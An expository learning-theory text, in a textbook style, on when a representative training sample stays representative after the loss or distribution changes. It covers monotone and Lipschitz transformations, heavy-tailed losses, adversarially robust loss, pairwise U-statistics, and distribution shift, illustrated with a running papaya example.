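Suppose a rule forecasts the probability that a papaya is tasty, and its loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for tasty, 0 for not tasty). The rule forecasts 1/2 on half of the island's papayas, so its loss on those is 1/2 whether or not they are tasty. It forecasts 0 or 1 on the other half and is wrong half the time. Its loss under D is 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

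Now suppose that, by chance, every papaya in S is one for which the rule forecasts 1/2. The average loss is 1/2 on S and 1/2 under D, so for the class containing only this rule, S is 0-representative. If we square the loss, the average on S becomes 1/4, but under D it is

1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/8.

The gap rises from 0 to 1/8, which is the variance of the loss under D. The losses in S have zero variance, and comparing averages can't show this difference.

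As a result, ERM can choose the worse rule. Suppose the class also contains a second rule whose absolute loss is 0.55 on every example. S is still 0-representative for the absolute loss. Under the squared loss, the second rule has a loss of 0.3025 on S and the forecasting rule has a loss of 0.25, so ERM returns the forecasting rule. But the forecasting rule's true squared loss is 0.375, which is higher than the second rule's 0.3025.

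This can't happen if we start from the 0-1 loss. That loss takes only two values, so any function of it is a rescaling plus a shift, and the first transfer rule applies.

### A condition that survives every monotone change

A stronger condition on S rules out such failures. Suppose that, for every rule h in H and every number t, the fraction of examples in S on which the loss exceeds t is within epsilon of the probability under D that the loss exceeds t. Then S is representative for every monotone function g of the loss, with a gap of at most epsilon times the range of g.

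To prove this, take a loss between 0 and 1 and a nondecreasing g, and write V = g(1) - g(0). For every example,

g(l(h, z)) = g(0) + ∫ from 0 to V of 1[ g(l(h, z)) - g(0) > s ] ds,

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up a strip of height ds for every level s that g has passed. Averaging both sides over S, taking the expectation under D and subtracting gives

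gap = ∫ from 0 to V of ( fraction of S above level s - probability under D of being above level s ) ds.

Since g is nondecreasing, being above level s means that the loss either exceeds some t or is at least some t. The condition covers the first case directly. The second is the limit of "exceeds t - 1/n" as n grows, and a limit of gaps no larger than epsilon is no larger than epsilon. So the integrand lies between -epsilon and epsilon, and the gap is at most epsilon × V. If g is decreasing, the same argument applies to -g.

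The set of papayas with forecasts of 1/2 fails this test. None of its losses exceeds 1/2, but under D the loss exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/4, so epsilon is at least 1/4. The theorem then allows a gap of up to 1/4 for the squared loss, and the actual gap is 1/8.

The function g can differ from rule to rule, and the learner can choose it after seeing the data, because the condition doesn't involve g. If g both rises and falls, it is a difference of two nondecreasing functions, and the bound is epsilon times the total amount that g rises and falls.

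For a finite class, the union bound gives the same sample size for this stronger condition as before. For one rule, the probability that the gap exceeds epsilon at any threshold is at most 2 exp(-2 m epsilon^2), by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality with the constant that Pascal Massart found in 1990. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single loss.

In *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022) extended uniform convergence over all thresholds to infinite classes. Each rule ranks the examples by loss, and a threshold only splits this ranking in two, so they count the different rankings that the class needs. If this number grows polynomially with m, the gap shrinks like sqrt(ln m / m). They wanted to support learners who care about measures beyond the average loss, such as the conditional value at risk. This is the average loss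 over the worst-off fraction alpha of cases, and it matters if an unrecorded minority may bear most of the errors. If the condition above holds with epsilon, this measure is accurate to within epsilon/alpha, or 10 epsilon for the worst-off tenth.

### Lipschitz losses and fresh samples

If the learner draws a fresh sample after the loss changes, it is enough that most sets are representative under the new loss, even if a particular set that was representative under the old loss no longer is. The main tool here is the contraction lemma. A function is rho-Lipschitz if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most rho times that amount. For example, squaring is 2-Lipschitz between 0 and 1. The lemma states that applying a rho-Lipschitz function to the values that the rules take on S multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most rho. The function can differ from example to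 example, so it can depend on the label y.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the lemma by dealing with one example at a time. Take rho = 1 and fix all the random signs except the first. Write a(h) for the value of rule h on the first example and rest(h) for the signed sum of its values on the others. Averaging over the two possible values of the first sign gives

(1/2) × max over h and h' of [ g(a(h)) - g(a(h')) + rest(h) + rest(h') ].

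Because g is 1-Lipschitz, the first difference is at most |a(h) - a(h')|. Swapping h and h' doesn't change rest(h) + rest(h'), so we can name the two rules in the order that makes a(h) - a(h') nonnegative and drop the absolute value. This leaves the same expression without g. Repeating the step for each example completes the proof.

The lemma provides the step from predictions to losses that linear predictors still needed. The absolute error is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, so its complexity is at most 1/sqrt(m), like that of the predictions themselves when the weights and inputs have length at most 1. For labels between -1 and 1, the squared error has a slope of up to 4, which gives 4/sqrt(m). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's resulting bound is

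L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2 rho / sqrt(m) + c sqrt( 2 ln(2/delta) / m ),

where c is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 examples and delta = 0.01, the margin is 0.085 for the absolute error and 0.21 for the squared error.

The 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, because it jumps when a prediction changes sign. A common workaround is the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as y times the prediction goes from 0 to 1. It is 1-Lipschitz and never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a bound on the ramp loss also limits the number of mistakes.

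The counterexample is consistent with this. Squaring a loss between 0 and 1 at most doubles the complexity, so a large fresh sample is still very likely to be representative. The set of papayas with forecasts of 1/2 was an unlucky draw, with a defect that didn't show up in the absolute loss.

A new loss can also have a different range. The birth-weight predictions needed 39,060 examples under the squared error, which has a range of 4, but need only 9,765 under the absolute error, which has a range of 2 (with epsilon = 0.05 in the units of each loss). If a prediction could be off by 10 kilograms, the squared error could reach 100, and the formula would give a sample size of about 24 million, however rare such errors are.

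### When the loss has no upper limit

If the loss is unbounded, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, and no sample size is enough without further assumptions about the distribution, even for a class with one rule. Suppose that a rule's loss is N with probability 1/N and 0 otherwise, so that its true risk is 1. If N is a million, 1,000 examples will all have zero loss with probability 0.999, which makes the empirical risk 0. The same happens with any larger sample if N is large enough.

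The usual remedy is to consider only distributions with a bounded moment, meaning a limit on the expected value of the loss raised to some power p. With p = 2, this limits the variance. The plain average then works, but the number of examples it needs can grow like a power of 1/delta. With variance 1, epsilon = 0.1 and delta = one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality gives a sample size of 100 million.

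The median-of-means estimator does much better. It splits the sample into batches, averages the losses in each batch and returns the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a batch of 4 × variance / epsilon^2 examples has an average within epsilon of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can be off by more than epsilon only if at least half of the batch averages are. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this with k batches is at most exp(-k/8). For the same settings, 111 batches of 400 examples are enough, or 44,400 in total. Covering 1,000 rules by the union bound takes 166 batches.

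The lemma about ERM still holds if the learner minimizes this estimate instead of the average loss, because the proof requires only that the estimate be within epsilon/2 of the true risk for every rule in H.

Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, proved a uniform guarantee for infinite classes with p anywhere between 1 and 2. Up to constants, the sample size is

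(v / epsilon^p)^(1/(p-1)) × ( ln N + ln(1/delta) ),

where v bounds the p-th moment of the losses around their means and N is the size of a finite class that approximates H. For p = 2 this gives the familiar 1/epsilon^2, but for p = 1.5 it gives 1/epsilon^3. The proof uses two ghost samples and swaps whole batch averages instead of single examples. The constants are far too large for practical use. With v = 1, p = 2 and epsilon = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 7,000 batches of ten million examples each. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) took a similar approach with a different estimator, devised by Olivier Catoni.

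A learner may still be able to use the sample average, though. Losses are usually nonnegative, so a rare huge loss can pull the average far above the true risk, but no single loss can pull it far below. If the expected squared loss is 1, the probability that the average of 1,000 losses falls more than 0.1 below the true risk is at most exp(-5), or 0.7%. For an overshoot of the same size, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of only 10%. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (Eshima, Esposito and Paudice, 2026) extended the one-sided bound to infinite classes with finite Rademacher complexity, even when the losses have infinite variance.

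ERM mainly needs the training loss not to fall far below the true loss for any rule in the class. The proof of the lemma also needs the training loss not to be far above the true loss, but only for the best rule in the class, which doesn't depend on the data. A single extreme loss on that rule can still spoil the result, so the probability of failure can shrink slowly as the sample grows. For the squared loss and a convex class, *Learning without Concentration* (2014) replaces the requirement that averages be close to their expectations with a "small-ball" assumption. Roughly, this assumption requires that any two different rules differ noticeably on a sizeable fraction of examples.

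### The adversarially robust loss

Some changes to the loss destroy uniform convergence altogether, even when the new loss takes only the values 0 and 1. The best-known case comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. For every input x, let U(x) be the set of altered versions an adversary could substitute, such as all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount. The robust loss of a rule on (x, y) is 1 if the rule gives the wrong answer on any member of U(x), and 0 otherwise.

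For the papayas, this could describe a softness gauge that is off by up to half a point. With threshold rules, the robust loss on any one papaya switches at most once as the threshold increases, so 100 papayas still produce at most 101 patterns of losses. A similar bound may not hold for other classes. The robust loss at x depends on the rule's predictions at other inputs, which may never appear in S, so the ordinary loss on S may give no information about the robust loss.

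*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows how bad this can be. Its example uses n inputs whose sets of altered versions don't overlap, and the correct answer for all of them is "yes". There is one rule for each of the 2^n subsets of these inputs. Each rule answers "no" at a single altered version of each input in its subset and "yes" everywhere else. No two rules answer "no" at the same point, and none of the points where the rules answer "no" is an original input.

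This class has a VC dimension of at most 1, because no two rules answer "no" to the same input. Shattering two inputs would require one rule that answers "no" to both and another that answers "no" to only the first. A rule's robust loss, however, is 1 on the inputs in its subset and 0 on the others, so the class produces all 2^n patterns of robust losses.

If D is uniform over the n inputs, every rule answers "yes" to all of them and has zero 0-1 loss, so every sample is 0-representative for that loss. But for any sample of n/2 examples, the rule whose subset is everything outside the sample has robust loss 0 on the sample and at least 1/2 under D. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the VC dimension gives no upper bound on the number of examples needed for the robust loss.

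The failure extends beyond ERM to every proper learner, meaning one that has to return a rule from H. Montasser and colleagues started with 3m inputs and kept only the rules with weak spots near exactly m of them. The distribution is uniform over 2m of the inputs, and the learner doesn't know which 2m. Some rule in the class is perfectly robust on this distribution because its weak spots are all near the other m inputs. A proper learner that sees m examples can at best choose a rule whose weak spots are all near the 2m or more unseen inputs. On average at least half of these weak spots are near inputs that the distribution can produce, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4. Combining infinitely many such classes, one for each m, gives a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

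This result is about a specially built class, and in 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether realistic neural networks have the same problem. Practitioners do see a related problem with adversarial training, which fits a network to altered versions of its training examples. The network's robust error is often much lower on the training set than on new data.

Uniform convergence holds again if the adversary's set U(x) contains at most k inputs for every x. The robust losses on m examples then depend only on the rule's answers to at most mk inputs. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most (e m k / d)^d patterns of answers, so the sample size depends on k only through log k. Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners cannot avoid some log k factor.

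Another option is to relax the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers a loss that ignores a small fraction of the possible alterations. For some classes this reduces the required sample size from order log(1/rho)/epsilon^2 to the ordinary 1/epsilon^2, where rho is the smallest ignored fraction that gives this reduction. If each U(x) were a continuous region, this loss would also remove the weak spots above, because single points make up a zero fraction of the region. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) instead compares the learner with the best rule under slightly larger alterations than the learner will face.

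Learners can also succeed against the full worst case if they may return a rule outside H. Montasser and colleagues proved that this works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every choice of U. In the construction above, it works because no two rules share a weak spot, so a majority vote of any three different rules answers "yes" everywhere. But their general bound on the sample size could be exponential in d, and they asked whether it could be made linear.

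*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proved that the answer is yes. Its method, bagging, runs robust ERM on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) used a similar method to show that order (d + ln(1/delta))/epsilon^2 examples are always enough, and that order (d + ln(1/delta))/epsilon are enough if some rule in H is perfectly robust. These are the same rates as for ordinary learning.

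Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the perfectly robust case uses a vote among the rules obtained by running robust ERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the training set. Example i is hard if the vote of the rules trained on subsets without i is wrong at some altered version z_i of example i, and q is the number of hard examples.

- At least half of the subsets without i give a rule that is wrong at z_i, so at least a quarter of all subsets do. A subset that contains i always gives a rule that is right there.
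- By averaging, at least 1/16 of all subsets give a rule that is wrong at q/5 or more of the points z_i.
- By Sauer's lemma, the rules in H can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on these q points (for q > d). So at least 2^m / (16 (eq/d)^d) subsets share one pattern with at least q/5 errors.
- All of those subsets must omit the q/5 or more examples where the errors occur, and at most 2^(m - q/5) subsets do.

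Together these give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d, which is false once q reaches 60d. So at most 60d of the m examples are hard, and the expected robust error on a new example is at most about 60d/m. The argument does not involve comparing a rule's robust loss on the sample with its robust loss under D.

The remaining problem is computation. Montasser's method runs robust ERM a number of times proportional to the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class after exchanging the roles of rules and inputs. The dual VC dimension equals d for halfspaces but is as large as 2^(d+1) - 1 for some classes. Montasser also proved that for some such classes, any learner that can use the class only through robust ERM needs at least that many runs, however many examples it has.

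## Losses defined on pairs of examples

Every loss so far has been computed on one example at a time. A paired loss l(h, z, z') is computed on two, which suits tasks where a mistake involves a pair of examples. For example, a fruit seller who wants the best papayas at the front of the stall needs a rule that puts papayas in order, and a mistake in the order always involves two papayas.

The theory that applies depends on where the pairs come from. Suppose that each customer buys two papayas and reports which one tasted better, and that different customers' reports are independent. Then the ordinary definition applies, with each pair as one example and D as the distribution of the pairs that customers take home. With 1,000 rules, epsilon = 0.05 and delta = 0.01, 2,442 reports are enough. The two papayas in a pair don't have to be independent. If the seller packs fruit from the same tree together,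 D describes such packs, and the guarantee applies to them.

The newcomer, by contrast, tasted 100 single papayas and can only form pairs afterwards. These make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, but each papaya belongs to 99 of them, so one odd papaya affects 99 losses. The pairs are therefore dependent even when the examples are independent. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, name this dependence as the main difficulty of pairwise learning.

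An average loss over the 4,950 pairs formed from 100 papayas can vary much more than an average over 4,950 independent pairs. As an artificial example, let a(z) be 1 if papaya z has a green skin and 0 otherwise, and let the paired loss be the average of a(z) and a(z'). Each papaya appears in equally many pairs, so the average loss over all 4,950 pairs is the fraction of green papayas among the 100. If half of the island's papayas are green, this fraction has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for an average over 4,950 independent pairs.

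### The definition for pairs built from single examples

Let z and z' be two independent draws from D, and write D × D for the distribution of the pair. The true risk of a rule is its expected loss on such a pair,

L_D×D(h) = E[ l(h, z, z') ],

and its empirical risk is the average over all pairs of different examples in S,

L_S(h) = ( sum over i ≠ j of l(h, z_i, z_j) ) / ( m(m - 1) ).

The training set S is epsilon-representative for the paired loss if |L_S(h) - L_D×D(h)| ≤ epsilon for every h in H. The lemma about ERM still holds, as it did for the median-of-means estimate. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, start their analysis of ranking from the same inequality.

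In ranking, the loss is 1 if the rule puts two examples in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Consider the rule "softer is better" for the newcomer's four softness bands, with no penalty for two papayas in the same band. It makes a mistake when a tasty papaya is in a lower band than a bad one. On the island, the probability of this for two random papayas is

2 × (0.06 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.11 + 0.20 × 0.07) = 0.060.

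In the sample, 293 of the 4,950 pairs (6 × 17 + 4 × 11 + 21 × 7) are in the wrong order, a fraction of 0.059.

When the only labels are "good" and "bad", people usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random good example scores at least as high as a random bad one. If a fraction p of examples is good, the AUC is 1 - L / (2p(1 - p)), where L is the ranking risk. For the island, the AUC is 1 - 0.060 / (2 × 0.56 × 0.44) = 0.88.

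Another common use is metric learning, which seeks a distance that is small between examples with the same label and large between examples with different labels. For instance, two photographs of one person should be close together. Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026) describe a family of losses for this task in *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*. In the hinge version, the loss is the distance if the two labels match; otherwise it is 2 minus the distance, or zero once the distance reaches 2. This loss is bounded only if the distances are.

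The rules in H can also take both inputs together instead of scoring each one separately. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning*, point out that differences of scores can't represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Disjoint pairs

The simplest way to restore independence is to use each example in only one pair. Pairing z_1 with z_2, z_3 with z_4 and so on gives m/2 independent draws from D × D, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. The finite-class formula then gives the number of pairs, so the 2,442 examples for 1,000 rules become 2,442 pairs, or 4,884 examples.

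The newcomer has to choose the pairs without looking at the papayas. Sorting the papayas by softness and pairing neighbours would make the two papayas in each pair much more alike than two random ones, so the average loss over these pairs would estimate the wrong risk.

Disjoint pairs are easy to analyse but use few of the possible comparisons, only 50 of 4,950 for a sample of 100 papayas. In *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions*, Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013) discuss learners that update as examples arrive one at a time. The older theory applies if such a learner is given consecutive disjoint pairs, but they report that it does worse in experiments than learners that compare each new example with stored earlier ones.

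### All pairs

Averaging the loss over all pairs gives a U-statistic. Wassily Hoeffding introduced these statistics in 1948 and proved the first exponential bounds for them in 1963. The sample variance is one example, since it is the average of (x - x')² / 2 over all pairs of observations.

Hoeffding's proof rewrites the average over dependent pairs as an average of averages over disjoint pairs. Four examples can be split into disjoint pairs in three ways: 12 and 34, 13 and 24, 14 and 23. Each split gives an average of two independent losses, and the mean of these three averages is the average over all six pairs. In general, for any ordering of the m examples, let V be the average loss over the k = floor(m/2) disjoint pairs formed by pairing the examples off in that order. The mean of V over all m! orderings is L_S(h), because every pair appears equally often.

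Each V obeys Hoeffding's inequality, but a union bound over m! orderings would be useless. The proof uses convexity instead. The exponential function is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. For any s > 0, therefore,

exp( s (L_S(h) - L_D×D(h)) ) ≤ average over orderings of exp( s (V - L_D×D(h)) ).

Now take expectations. V has the same distribution for every ordering, so the right-hand side is the expectation for a single set of k disjoint pairs. For an average of k independent losses between 0 and 1, that expectation is at most exp(s² / (8k)), which is the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality. By Markov's inequality,

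P( L_S(h) - L_D×D(h) ≥ epsilon ) ≤ exp( s² / (8k) - s epsilon ).

The best choice is s = 4k epsilon, which makes the right-hand side exp(-2k epsilon²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

P( |L_S(h) - L_D×D(h)| ≥ epsilon ) ≤ 2 exp( -2 floor(m/2) epsilon² ).

Pitcan (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics*, gives this proof in full and compares it with a direct use of McDiarmid's inequality. Changing one example changes L_S(h) by at most 2/m, so McDiarmid's inequality gives an exponent half as large. The ordering argument therefore needs only half as many examples.

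The required sample size is still 4,884, the same as for disjoint pairs, because the bound for all pairs comes from the bound for disjoint ones. The estimate itself is more accurate than that. To see why, split the loss of a fixed rule into

l(z, z') - L = a(z) + a(z') + r(z, z'),

where a(z) is the expected loss of a pair that contains z, minus the overall risk L, and r is whatever remains. Let A and R be the variances of a and r. Disjoint pairs give a variance of (4A + 2R)/m. With all pairs, the a terms still contribute 4A/m, since there are only m examples to average over. But the remainders of different pairs are uncorrelated, and there are m(m - 1)/2 of them, so they contribute only 2R / (m(m - 1)).

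For "softer is better", the island's percentages give A = 0.0078 and R = 0.041. The estimate of the ranking risk has a standard deviation of 0.034 with the 50 disjoint pairs and 0.018 with all 4,950 pairs. The newcomer would need about 350 papayas to reach 0.018 with disjoint pairs. Among estimates that are unbiased for every distribution, the average over all pairs has the smallest variance.

Pitcan also measured how loose the bounds are. For the sample variance of 1,000 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, 95% of simulated errors were below 0.0046, while Hoeffding's bound guarantees only that the error is below 0.030. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the paired loss, lowers this limit to 0.014.

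The bound changes if the data consist of two separate samples, one of good examples and one of bad. Each independent pair then takes one example from each sample, so the number of independent pairs is the size of the smaller sample. For the newcomer's 53 tasty and 47 bad papayas, the bound on the AUC uses 47 pairs and gives a margin of 0.20 at delta = 0.05. A medical test tried on 10,000 healthy people and 50 sick ones gives only 50 independent pairs, and testing more healthy people doesn't tighten the bound.

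When m is odd, floor(m/2) discards one example. *Learning from networked examples* (2014) showed that the exponent can use m/2 instead. The proof gives every pair the weight 1/(m - 1), so the weights of the pairs containing any one example add up to 1, and all the weights add up to m/2. *Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) proved the same for samples drawn without replacement, such as 101 papayas from a market that sells 500. For pairs the gain is small, from 50 to 50.5 in this example. It is larger for losses on larger groups, and approaches a factor of two if the group is nearly as large as the sample. The new bound still does not depend on the size of the market, so it leaves a positive margin even for a newcomer who buys all 500 papayas and therefore has no sampling error.

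### All pairs and infinite classes

For a finite class, the union bound works as before. For an infinite class, the ghost-sample argument doesn't carry over directly, because it requires that swapping an example with its ghost change the sign of just one term of the average. In a paired average, the swap changes every pair that contains the example, and the new pairs mix real and ghost examples. *On the Generalization Ability of Online Learning Algorithms for Pairwise Loss Functions* (Kar, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem for learners that process a stream of examples by first taking the expectation over one member of each pair. This leaves a function of a single example, so a swap again affects only one term.

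The ordering argument is enough for a fixed training set. The largest gap of an average is at most the average of the largest gaps, so the expected largest gap over all pairs is at most that over disjoint pairs. Disjoint pairs are independent, so the earlier arguments using ghost samples, random signs and VC dimension apply to them. Clémençon and colleagues conclude that if the ranking rules have VC dimension d as a class of yes-or-no rules on pairs, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most of order sqrt(d/m).

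They also note that an ERM learner using only disjoint pairs gets the same guarantee, so this bound does not reflect the smaller variance of the all-pairs average. To benefit from that smaller variance, they assume that a, now computed for the difference in loss between a rule and the best possible rule, has small variance whenever the rule is nearly as good as the best one. Under this noise assumption, the excess risk shrinks faster than sqrt(d/m).

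### Sampled pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of m, so 10,000 examples give about 50 million pairs. A learner that can't afford them all can draw B pairs at random, with replacement, and average over those. Given the data, the sampled pairs are independent draws from a fixed list whose average is L_S(h). Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the extra error, and adding it to the error of L_S(h) gives, for one rule and with probability at least 1 - delta, a margin of

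sqrt( ln(4/delta) / (2 floor(m/2)) ) + sqrt( ln(4/delta) / (2B) ).

With 10,000 examples and delta = 0.01, averaging over all pairs gives a margin of 0.023. Sampling 100,000 pairs, 1/500 of the total, gives 0.030. The first term doesn't depend on B, so sampling far more pairs than there are examples brings little further improvement.

Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended this from one rule to whole classes. They proved that ERM keeps the 1/sqrt(m) rate when it uses a number of sampled pairs proportional to m. *Scaling Up ROC-Optimizing Support Vector Machines* (2025) uses the result to speed up a classifier trained to maximize the AUC.

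*Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (Davy, Clémençon and Laclau, June 2026) examines how best to choose the pairs. Its theory and experiments both show that drawing pairs directly is much better than drawing a small set of examples and using every pair within it. One of its data sets has 13,233 photographs of faces, which form over 87 million pairs. With a budget of 13,233 pairs, using every pair within a small set covers only about 163 photographs, while drawing pairs directly covers about 11,400.

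They also allow some pairs to have a higher chance of selection than others. Each selected pair then counts with a weight of one over its probability, so a pair chosen with probability 0.01 stands for 100 pairs, and the estimate remains unbiased. The ideal probability is proportional to the typical size of the pair's loss (its root mean square), given whatever cheap information is available beforehand. For films, this information was their popularity and average rating. For faces, it was a set of visual attributes linked to false matches. The table gives the factor by which each choice reduced the variance of the estimated loss, with as many pairs as examples:

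| Data | Correlation of cheap information with the loss | Drawing pairs instead of examples | Informed instead of equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with few important pairs | 0.97 | 9 | 105 |
| Film ratings (MovieLens) | 0.51 | 42 | 3.8 |
| Citation network (Cora) | 0.36 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Faces (LFW) | 0.16 | 77 | 2.5 |

On the three real data sets, drawing pairs directly mattered far more than choosing them cleverly, and it takes no extra work. Weighting also mattered in the training experiments, where a method that favoured difficult pairs without reweighting them stopped improving early because it was minimizing the wrong average. With weighted sampling, the face-recognition model matched the false-acceptance rate of full training after about 900,000 pairs, compared with roughly 80 million for full training.

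Davy and colleagues proved that their weighted scheme also keeps the 1/sqrt(m) rate for learning when the number of sampled pairs is proportional to the number of examples. Their sampling probabilities depend only on the easily obtained information. If the learner adjusts the probabilities during training in response to the losses, the guarantee must account for the adjustment. Zhou, Lei and Kabán derived bounds for this case that grow as the sampling moves away from equal probabilities.

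### The product trick

Paired losses also help with a problem that doesn't look like one about pairs. Suppose that g(z) is some number that depends on an example, and the learner wants the square of its expected value. For instance, g could be a forecast minus the outcome, and the learner might want to penalize rules whose forecasts are too high or too low on average. The squared expectation is not an expected loss on single examples, since squaring comes after averaging. But the expected product of two independent quantities is the product of their expectations, so

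( E[g(z)] )² = E[ g(z) g(z') ]

for independent draws z and z' from D. The squared expectation is therefore the true risk of the paired loss g(z) g(z'), and everything above applies to it. The analysis of invariant risk minimization uses this trick on a gradient.

The obvious estimate, squaring the sample average, is biased. Write G for the average of g over S and mu for its expected value. The variance of G is E[G²] - mu², and for m independent examples it is also Var(g)/m. So

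E[G²] = mu² + Var(g)/m,

and the squared average is too high by Var(g)/m on average. Suppose that g is +1 or -1 with equal probability. Then mu² = 0 and Var(g) = 1, so with m = 100 the squared average has an expected value of 0.01.

The bias is larger for noisier quantities, so it can change which rule looks best. If one rule has mean 0 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.08 and variance 0.1, then with 100 examples their expected squared averages are 0.0100 and 0.0074. The second rule looks better, although its true squared mean is 0.0064 and the first rule's is 0.

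Averaging g(z_i) g(z_j) over all pairs of different examples removes the bias. This doesn't require a loop over pairs, because the average equals

( (sum of g)² - (sum of g²) ) / ( m(m - 1) ),

which takes one pass through the data. The same number is G² - s²/m, where s² is the usual sample variance of g. In other words, the paired estimate is the squared average minus an estimate of its bias. It can be negative, although mu² can't. If 50 of the 100 values are +1 and 50 are -1, the squared average is 0 and the paired estimate is -0.0101.

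Using all pairs helps especially when mu = 0, because the expected value of g(z) g(z') given z is then zero. The a terms in the earlier decomposition vanish, leaving only the remainders. In the example with 100 values of +1 or -1, the standard deviation is 0.141 for 50 disjoint pairs and 0.014 for all pairs. Pitcan simulated the loss (x - 1/2)(x' - 1/2) for numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The 95% error fell from 0.0048 with 50 numbers to 0.00005 with 5,000, a rate of 1/m instead of 1/sqrt(m). Bernstein's inequality for U-statistics doesn't reflect this faster rate, and its bound was about 100 times too large with 5,000 numbers.

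### Squaring without pairs

The learner can also avoid paired losses altogether. Suppose that g always lies between -B and B, and that S is epsilon-representative for g, meaning that |G - mu| ≤ epsilon. Then

|G² - mu²| = |G - mu| × |G + mu| ≤ epsilon × 2B,

because G and mu both lie between -B and B. If g depends on the rule h and S is epsilon-representative for all the rules at once, the bound 2B epsilon holds for all of them at once. The proof uses no probability, so it doesn't matter how S came to be representative.

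The bound is much smaller for rules whose mean is near zero. Since |G + mu| is at most 2|mu| + epsilon, the error is at most 2|mu| epsilon + epsilon², which is epsilon² when mu = 0.

A similar argument works for any paired loss. Suppose that S is epsilon-representative, in the ordinary sense, for the loss l(h, ·, z') for every rule h and every fixed second example z'. We can then replace the average over the second example by its expectation, and do the same for the first. Each step changes the result by at most epsilon, so the average over all m² ordered pairs, including each example paired with itself, is within 2 epsilon of L_D×D(h). For a loss between 0 and 1, the self-pairs change the average by at most 1/m. For the product loss, fixing z' multiplies g by a number no larger than B, so each step changes the result by at most B epsilon and the total bound is again 2B epsilon. This argument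 needs a stricter condition on S, which has to cover every combination of a rule and a fixed example.

### When each route is better

Suppose a learner has 1,000 rules with B = 1 and must estimate every squared mean to within 0.05 with delta = 0.01. The direct route needs S to be 0.025-representative for g, which has a range of 2, and this takes 39,060 examples. The products in the paired route also have a range of 2, but the tolerance is 0.05, so it takes 9,765 pairs, or 19,530 examples.

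The proofs for the squared average and the paired estimate differ, but the two values are nearly equal. With 19,530 examples, the values differ by at most B²/(m - 1), or about 0.00005. So a learner with a large sample can compute the squared average and still use the guarantee for the paired estimate.

If the rules of interest have means near zero, the direct route needs far fewer examples. With 489 examples, S is very likely to be 0.224-representative for all 1,000 quantities, and every rule with mu = 0 then has a squared average of at most 0.05. The ordering bound can't match this because it is the same for a product with mean zero as for any other loss. The direct route is also the natural choice when the learner already knows that S is representative for g, or needs a smooth function of the mean other than its square.

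The paired estimate is better when the learner combines many small samples. Suppose it processes 1,000 batches of ten examples, squares the average of g in each batch, and averages the squares. If g is +1 or -1 with equal probability, the result will be close to 0.1 instead of the true value, 0. More batches won't help, because every batch has the same bias of 1/10. The paired estimates have no bias, so their errors largely cancel in the average over the 1,000 batches, which has a standard deviation of only 0.005.

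## Changing the distribution

The newcomer's 100 papayas are 0.03-representative for the three rules on the island where they grew. Suppose the newcomer now takes the rules to a neighbouring island with a different distribution, D', where the rules' true risks may differ.

### The triangle bound

Let d be the largest gap between L_D(h) and L_D'(h) over the rules in H. If S is epsilon-representative for D, then for every h in H

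|L_S(h) - L_D'(h)| ≤ |L_S(h) - L_D(h)| + |L_D(h) - L_D'(h)| ≤ epsilon + d.

So S is (epsilon + d)-representative for D'. By the ERM lemma, ERM returns a rule whose true risk under D' is at most 2(epsilon + d) above the lowest in the class.

The total variation distance between D and D' is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Under the 0-1 loss, the expected loss of a rule h is the probability of the event "h makes a mistake", so d is at most the total variation distance. The same limit holds for every loss between 0 and 1, because the expected loss is the average, over all t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t.

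With epsilon = 0.03 and a total variation distance of 0.1, the sample is 0.13-representative for D', and ERM may be up to 0.26 worse than the best rule. More papayas from the first island can reduce the 0.03 but not the 0.1.

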